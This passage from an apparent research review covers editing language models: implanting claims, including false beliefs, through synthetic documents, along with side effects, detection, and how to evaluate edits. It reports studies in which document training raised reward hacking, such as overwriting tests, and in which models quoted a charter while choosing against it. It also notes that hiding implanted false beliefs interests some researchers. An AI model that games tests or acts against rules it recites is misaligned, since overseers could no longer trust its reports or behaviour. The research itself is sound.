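They generated 200 to 500 documents for each training claim and put the claim in the marked field before each document. The loss covered only the document, so the model learned to write as if the claim were true. The training data also included true claims, as well as ordinary instructions where the field was empty or irrelevant. At test time, they filled the field with a claim for which the model had seen no documents.

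The ordinary document-trained models in the comparison used 10,000 documents per claim. The new method's main training set had about 497,000 documents covering 1,025 claims, which is roughly as many documents as ordinary training uses for 50 claims. The new method therefore saves documents only if someone wants to test more than about 50 claims.

The researchers counted an answer as showing belief if it used the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B did this 9% of the time before training, 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000. A further stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the model for using the claim without citing the prompt.

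The new method did almost as well as ordinary document training on indirect reasoning, but worse on practical tasks and in conversations where the user objected. In a test with 80 claims, the model kept to the claim after two objections in 47% of conversations, or 55% with reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% for the original model.

Sutradhar and Roger translated the model's hidden states into words and counted terms such as "false" and "wrong". They report the average count per token position, measured just after the model had processed the claim.

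| Model | False claim in the field | True claim in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.534 | 0.007 |
| Trained to accept the field | 0.013 | 0.010 |

This may look like belief only because the model has learned to stop checking anything in that field. The same false statements produced almost none of these words in the field but still produced some elsewhere in the system prompt. Before reinforcement learning, the number of these words also didn't predict which claims the model would defend.

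Results were less encouraging for a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on 1,000 or 4,000 claims, it used the claim about 90% of the time, but used it without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it was mostly following the prompt openly. That may be fine for someone who only wants the model to use new information, and ordinary in-context editing may be enough.

### Spread and detection

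Document training can make a model bring up its new claim too often. In one example, researchers trained a model on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. The model then mentioned the drug when asked about careers in health policy.

*Believe It or Not* reduced this problem by mixing in ordinary web pages and by starting each synthetic document with a short marker that was left out of the loss. The model then learns to bring up the topic when it sees the marker, but not everywhere else. Even with both measures, the edited model mentioned the topic somewhat more than the original model did.

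Training on synthetic documents can also make a model worse at telling real things from fictional ones. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether things were real or fictional, including invented ones such as the mineral "orrenite" and the Ondari River. The score was the average probability of "real" for real things minus the average for invented ones, so a perfect score is 1. The original model scored 0.938. Models trained in the ordinary way on documents about one claim averaged 0.620, while the model trained to accept claims from its prompt scored 0.842.

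The drop occurred because the model rated invented things as more likely to be real, not because it rated real things as less likely to be. After ordinary document training, the average probability it gave to an invented thing being real rose from 0.008 to 0.343. One likely reason is that the documents describe nonexistent people, studies and places as if they were real. Tests of general ability did not detect this change, so a locality test for document training should include invented names.

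These changes also make the edit easier to detect. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted claim, probably because the documents had described it as surprising. Detection matters most to researchers who want to hide a false belief, but a developer making an open correction should still tell the document writer not to present the new fact as surprising.

### Documents about how an assistant behaves

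Documents can describe a disposition as well as a fact. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues tested whether a model would start to behave as the documents described. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that violates the intent of the request, such as rewriting a program's tests so that they always pass.

One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking and the other described it as never doing so, but neither contained demonstrations. In the largest of a series of models, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. The descriptions therefore changed the model's behaviour, but only to a limited extent, even after 92 to 150 million tokens of documents. Some of the criteria for reward hacking were also vague, and a harmless answer could count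 if its language was too elaborate.

Normal assistant training then removed the most harmful effects, including attempts to overwrite tests, leaving only small changes in milder behaviour. The documents also seem to have made the models less capable.

Adding synthetic documents earlier, during pretraining, may have a larger effect. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) included documents about well-behaved AI systems while training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Misalignment scores fell from 45% to 9%, and later training weakened the effect but didn't remove it. Someone editing a finished model can't use this method because it requires control over pretraining.

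Documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which learning to reward hack also led to other bad behaviour. Training on documents that broke the association between the two eliminated this effect. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers combined documents with example conversations to teach Gemini 3 Flash good traits. They credit the conversations with making the traits hold in unfamiliar situations.

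Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested how well a motive described in documents persists after the model is trained on examples of a task. Their models chose ships for trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers who follow a charter of rules, and another described dispatchers who maximise profit. After 190 million tokens of documents and general instruction training, the models learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

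In cases where the motives conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after training on the charter documents, and chose profit 92% of the time after training on the profit documents. When the researchers replaced 164 of the task examples (2%) with ones favouring the opposite motive, these figures fell to 13% for the charter and 46% for profit.

Only 2% of the examples distinguished between the two motives, and all of them conflicted with the documents. The other 98% fitted both motives, so the result is less strange than the 2% figure suggests. Still, real training data could easily contain a similar number of bad examples by accident.

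The model that now followed the charter only 13% of the time still described and endorsed its rules about as often as before. In a separate experiment that used reinforcement learning instead of the worked examples, some models quoted the charter while reasoning but still chose the cheaper ship. They had kept the knowledge from the documents, but it no longer determined what they did.

The models also followed rules poorly when those rules appeared only in the documents. In this experiment, the task examples taught five of the charter's seven clauses. Charter documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B. These documents included stories of models following the two clauses, and the improvement shrank in both models when Baines and colleagues replaced the stories with general descriptions of the same length. A company that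 wants its assistant to point out mistakes would therefore do better to include examples of it doing so, and to remove examples where it gives in to a confident user.

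## Testing whether an edit has worked

A model can quote a rule while breaking it, as some of the models trained on the charter did, so a test must do more than ask for the new content. Suppose a shop used to pay refunds as soon as a customer showed a receipt. Staff must now inspect the item, ask a manager to approve any refund over £100, and only then pay. After editing the new procedure into its assistant, the shop could run these tests in order.

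| Test | Example | Failure it catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The edited prompt | "How do I process a refund?", worded as in the edit | The edit did not take |
| 2. Rewordings | "She wants her money back. What now?" | The new steps appear only after one phrasing |
| 3. Free generation at length | "Write the refunds page of the staff handbook" | Repetition, contradictions, old steps returning |
| 4. Questions that depend on the edit | "He has a receipt for this £140 coat. Can I pay him?" | The model recites the procedure but doesn't use it |
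| 5. Near cases that must not change | Exchanging a shirt for another size | The new steps spread to other procedures |
| 6. General ability | Arithmetic, summaries, ordinary conversation | Damage to the whole model |
| 7. Later edits | Tests 1 to 6 again, after the next changes | New edits overwrite this one |

The quick tests come first, because an edit that fails them isn't worth testing further. But passing them is only weak evidence that the edit will pass the other tests. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, point out that many different models would give the right answer to the edited prompt but behave differently elsewhere. The edit request doesn't determine which of these models the editing method will produce.

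The shop should also run tests 1 to 6 on the unedited assistant, since it may already get some of the answers right.

### Teacher forcing and free generation

Many of the near-perfect reliability scores for editing methods come from teacher forcing, which gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the target answer before it predicts each new one. In free generation, the model continues from the tokens it has produced itself.

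Teacher forcing: ŷⱼ = argmax P(y | prompt, y*₁ … y*ⱼ₋₁)

Free generation: ŷⱼ = argmax P(y | prompt, ŷ₁ … ŷⱼ₋₁)

Suppose an edit should change someone's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and count each word as one token. The edit fails, and the model still starts its answer with "Illinois". Under teacher forcing, the researcher supplies "Massachusetts" anyway, and almost any model will continue with "Institute of Technology". The model gets three of the four tokens right and scores 75%, even though it gives the old employer in free generation.

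Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such scoring matters. They built QAEdit, a benchmark of 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets, and edited models to correct their wrong answers. Averaged over six editing methods, the edited versions of Llama 2 7B Chat answered 38.5% of these questions correctly, compared with about 96% in conventional tests. Harder questions explain little of the drop, since scores on older benchmarks also fell when they were scored in the same realistic way. Average reliability over three models went from 95.6% to 43.8% on zsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

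The realistic test differs from the conventional one in four ways. The table adds them one at a time for Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 QAEdit questions. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Change to the test | Fine-tuning | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (conventional test) | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| An instruction comes before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
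| Free generation replaces teacher forcing | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
| A judge model replaces counting matching tokens | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| The answer runs until the model stops | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

The last change causes the largest drop for all four methods, although the size of each drop depends partly on the order of the changes. Conventional tests cut the answer off at the length of the target, which removes whatever the model would have written next. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in physics and then kept repeating his name. Another model, asked about April Fools' Day, gave the right answer and then added a false statement.

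It helps to count repeated answers separately from false statements, because a model that repeats the right answer may have learned the fact but not when to stop. Adding an end-of-answer token to the edit's target might fix the repetition, but it wouldn't fix a false statement.

Newer work has begun to use free generation. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats it as a core measure because teacher forcing hides errors that build up as a model generates text.

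### Word overlap, similarity and judges

Freely generated text still has to be scored, and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, can score a wrong answer above a correct one. In the example above, the old answer, "Illinois Institute of Technology", scores 75% because it shares three of its four words with the new one, while "MIT", which is correct, scores zero because it shares none.

Embedding scores such as BERTScore would probably handle "MIT" better, but they can also be high for wrong answers on the right topic, as they were on UnKEBench. They are a poor choice for procedures because "inspect the item, then pay" and "pay, then inspect the item" share a topic and use the same words, but only one is the new procedure.

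A judge model can detect this difference, but its scores depend on its instructions. If it isn't shown the edit, it may mark a deliberately false new answer as wrong and the true old answer as right. Ye and colleagues therefore instructed their judge to give zero to any answer based on the old fact. They also allowed four points out of five for an answer that uses the new fact but contains a mild additional error, because edited models produce made-up details. After an edit moved a German railway station to Switzerland, one model correctly listed Switzerland's official languages but also placed the station in the canton of Aargau, which was not part of the edit.

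On 100 answers, that judge's scores for using the new fact correlated at 0.88 with human ratings. This is good agreement, but the answers were short and factual. Before trusting a judge with refund procedures, the shop should test it on answers whose quality is already known, such as a fluent one that leaves out the manager's approval.

### Longer texts

Rosati, Gonzales and colleagues (2024), in *Long-form evaluation of model editing*, were among the first to test edits by having the model write whole passages. In their protocol, LEME, the edited model writes two articles. If the edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, one article is about the tower and the other about the Champ de Mars, the Paris park where it stands. Raters check whether the articles reflect the edit, preserve other facts, avoid contradicting themselves or each other, stay on topic and read naturally.

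For 12 edits, graduate students rated articles written by an unedited Llama 2 7B Chat, the same model after a ROME edit, and the researchers. The ROME articles reflected the edit well, but the students rated them below the unedited model's articles on most of the other qualities. In a larger test with 300 edits and automatic ratings, ROME and MEMIT changed other facts more often than the other methods did. Scores on the long texts had little or no correlation with the usual short-answer scores, so a method's reliability score was a poor predictor of the quality of its articles.

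The measure of preserved facts may be too strict. One fact the model must include in the article about the tower is the tower's country, which should change if the tower moves to Rome.

Free generation has since become more common in editing research, but Yang and colleagues, Ren and colleagues, and Ye and colleagues all use it to score answers to single questions. The ratings of complete plans in *SCEDIT* come closer to what LEME was meant to measure.

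### Questions that depend on the edit

Writing dependent questions by hand is slow, so *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues, 2026) automates it. The program starts from 831 questions in one existing benchmark and 961 in another, and searches the DBpedia database for the people and places they mention. A tool called AMIE3 finds rules in the results, and a language model then writes questions and answers based on those rules.

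The largest reported gap in F1 score between edited facts and their consequences is 24 percentage points. In that case, GPT-2 Large was fine-tuned and scored 24.6 on the edited facts and 0.5 on the consequences. GPT-2 Medium edited with ROME scored 16.4 and 8.7.

These questions may not measure consequences. When the researchers edited knowledge neurons in GPT-2 XL, the model scored 1.3 on the edited facts but 14.3 on what supposedly followed from them. A model that hasn't learned a fact can't be reasoning from it, so many of the answers probably don't depend on the edit. One sample question starts from where Carl Sagan worked and ends by asking for his occupation. Another assumes that if the actress Valerie Hobson becomes Australian, her husband does too, which is at best probable. The study also tested only GPT-2 models, which are poor at this kind of reasoning.

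Ye and colleagues obtained much better results by changing how they questioned the model. They used EVOKE, a benchmark of false edits, one of which changes where the musician Spike Hughes comes from, from London to Philadelphia. After that edit, the model should answer "cheesesteak" to the dependent question of which famous food people associate with the city he comes from. Earlier tests had the model complete a text and compared the probabilities of fixed answers. Ye and colleagues instead asked the question in an ordinary chat message and let the model reply freely. They made one edit at a time, and their judge scored the use of the new fact from 0 to 100.

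| Method | Qwen1.5-0.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 8.4 | 3.4 | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 33.0 | 17.8 | 16.6 | 49.6 |
| MEND | 25.2 | 9.6 | 21.6 | 43.0 |
| ROME | 49.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 | 65.8 |
| MEMIT | 47.4 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 60.8 |

The unedited models scored low, so the improvement came from the edits. The researchers list the models in order of ability and conclude that more capable models make better use of an edit. That conclusion holds for ROME and MEMIT but not for fine-tuning or MEND, which did worse on Llama 3.1 8B than on the smallest model.

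The average score can also be misleading. ROME averaged 65.8 on Qwen3.5-9B, but the judge gave full marks to 56.7% of the answers and zero to 24.2%. The edit usually either worked or had no effect, rather than producing answers that were about two-thirds right.

In 81.3% of its correct answers after a ROME edit, this model reasoned step by step, first stating the edited fact and then using it. Having room to recall the new fact first may explain why a chat reply can succeed where text completion fails.

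### When the old answer comes back

Writing out reasoning steps helps only if the model recalls the new fact. Ren and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which is trained to reason at length before it answers. After the full sequence of zsRE edits with AlphaEdit, its reliability was 46.0% and its portability was 7.6%. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a reliability of 69.5%. With single ROME edits, the DeepSeek model's reliability was 36.0% and its portability was 18.0%.

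Individual cases suggest that some edits failed because the model produced the right next token but then went back to the old knowledge in its written reasoning. In other cases it made up an explanation for the new answer or lost track of the question. The researchers don't count how often each happened, so the share of failures due to old knowledge is unknown. The same model did much better when SCR retrieved the new facts into its prompt (90.0% reliability and 45.3% portability), so the questions themselves were not too hard for it.

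Ye and colleagues saw something similar in an ordinary chat reply, where the edited model stated the new fact, retracted it, and then answered using the old one. A test that checked only the first few words would have counted the edit as a success.

*Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) calls an edit superficial when the model gives the new answer to the usual prompt but returns to the old one under other suitable prompts. To find out why, the researchers edited Llama 3 8B Instruct with ROME and MEMIT. They translated the output of each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention block) into word probabilities, and found heads in later layers that still carried the old answer to the end of the prompt. Switching off the strongest of these heads partly reduced the return to the old answer. This suggests that the old answer can remain in parts of the model that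 the edit never changed, but that these heads are only part of the explanation.

For the shop, this means adding prompts that might elicit the old procedure, such as a customer saying that the assistant paid her immediately last time. If the assistant writes out its reasoning, someone should read that too, because a correct final answer can follow from wrong steps. In *Reason-KE++* (Wu, Ding and colleagues, 2025), where the new facts were in the prompt, training that rewarded only the final answer made final answers more accurate, but "hop accuracy" was only 19%. Hop accuracy seems to measure whether the model had split the question into the right number of steps.

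### Near cases

Locality scores often compare the edited model's answers with a benchmark's answers, even if the model didn't give those answers before the edit. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, put 2,000 of zsRE's locality questions to an unedited Llama 3 8B Instruct. Only about 33% of its answers agreed with the benchmark's. Under teacher forcing, the model got 40.6% of the tokens right on the questions where it agreed and 37.6% on the rest, so the score hardly distinguishes questions the model can answer from those it can't.

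CounterFact's locality test has a different weakness, which is that it checks only whether the model still assigns a higher probability to the old object than to the new one. A model can pass even if the edit has made some third answer the most probable.

Liu and colleagues propose comparing the model with itself. Their simplest measure is the divergence between its predictions for the first token of the answer, before and after the edit:

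change(q) = KL( P_before(next token | q) ‖ P_after(next token | q) )

This measure needs no reference answer and detects small shifts. But it can miss a change later in the answer or count a harmless rewording as a change, so it works best alongside a comparison of complete answers, like the locality tests for passages.

Some of the questions should be about the edited subject itself. In Ye and colleagues' tests on Qwen3.5-9B, ROME made the new object more probable than the right answer in 67.3% of questions about the subject's other properties. The same method on the same model scored 65.8 on dependent questions, so an edit can be useful and damaging at once. The researchers measured the damage only by text completion, and chat replies might show less of it.

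Some of this error may also be avoidable. On Llama 3.1 8B, lowering MEMIT's learning rate from 0.5 to 0.01 and allowing more steps reduced it more than a method designed for that purpose did.

### General ability and later edits

A check of general ability should include tasks that require writing and reasoning, because multiple-choice exams such as MMLU often miss damage. It also has to be run after as many edits as the model will receive in use. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on the reasoning model, ten ROME edits lowered average accuracy on reasoning tests by only 2.7 points, but after 100 edits accuracy was close to zero. With AlphaEdit, accuracy fell very little even after 100 edits, despite the method's low portability.

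Earlier edits also need retesting after later ones are made, because an edit that works at first can fail as more are added. Yang and colleagues made 1,000 QAEdit edits in sequence, then tested all of them. Reliability averaged 9.3% across all methods and models. Fine-tuning did best, at 40.5%, but badly damaged unrelated answers. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer, but its reliability was about 2%. In a smaller experiment with five batches of 20 MEMIT edits, the first batch worked well initially but deteriorated sharply as later batches were added.

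### An invented scorecard

The invented numbers below show how the shop might interpret its results for the new refund procedure. The task score comes from 50 simulated customers. A task counts as correct only if the assistant follows every step in order, much as event-level scoring requires every answer to be right.

| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit | Decision it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
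| Edited prompt | 0% | 98% | Don't repeat the edit: it took |
| Rewordings | 2% | 71% | Add more phrasings to the edit request |
| Complete refund tasks | 18% | 22% | Don't let the assistant handle refunds |
| Near cases unchanged | 100% | 95% | Check the 5% by hand for costly mistakes |
| General ability kept | 100% | 99% | No need to restore the old weights |

The unedited assistant has no knowledge of the procedure but already averages 44%, because an unchanged model gets full marks on the last two measures. The edit raises the average by 33 points, to 77%, but raises the number of tasks done correctly only from 9 to 11 out of 50.

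Fifty tasks are enough for this decision, although the sample is small. With 11 successes, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 13% to 35%, and even 35% is far too low for an assistant that pays out money.

Staff could use the assistant to look up the procedure, as long as they use the tested wording. Before trying another edit, the shop should run the same 50 tasks on the unedited assistant with the procedure in its prompt. If the assistant scores well, the shop doesn't need to change the weights. If it again scores around 22%, it probably has trouble carrying out the steps, and a better edit is unlikely to help.
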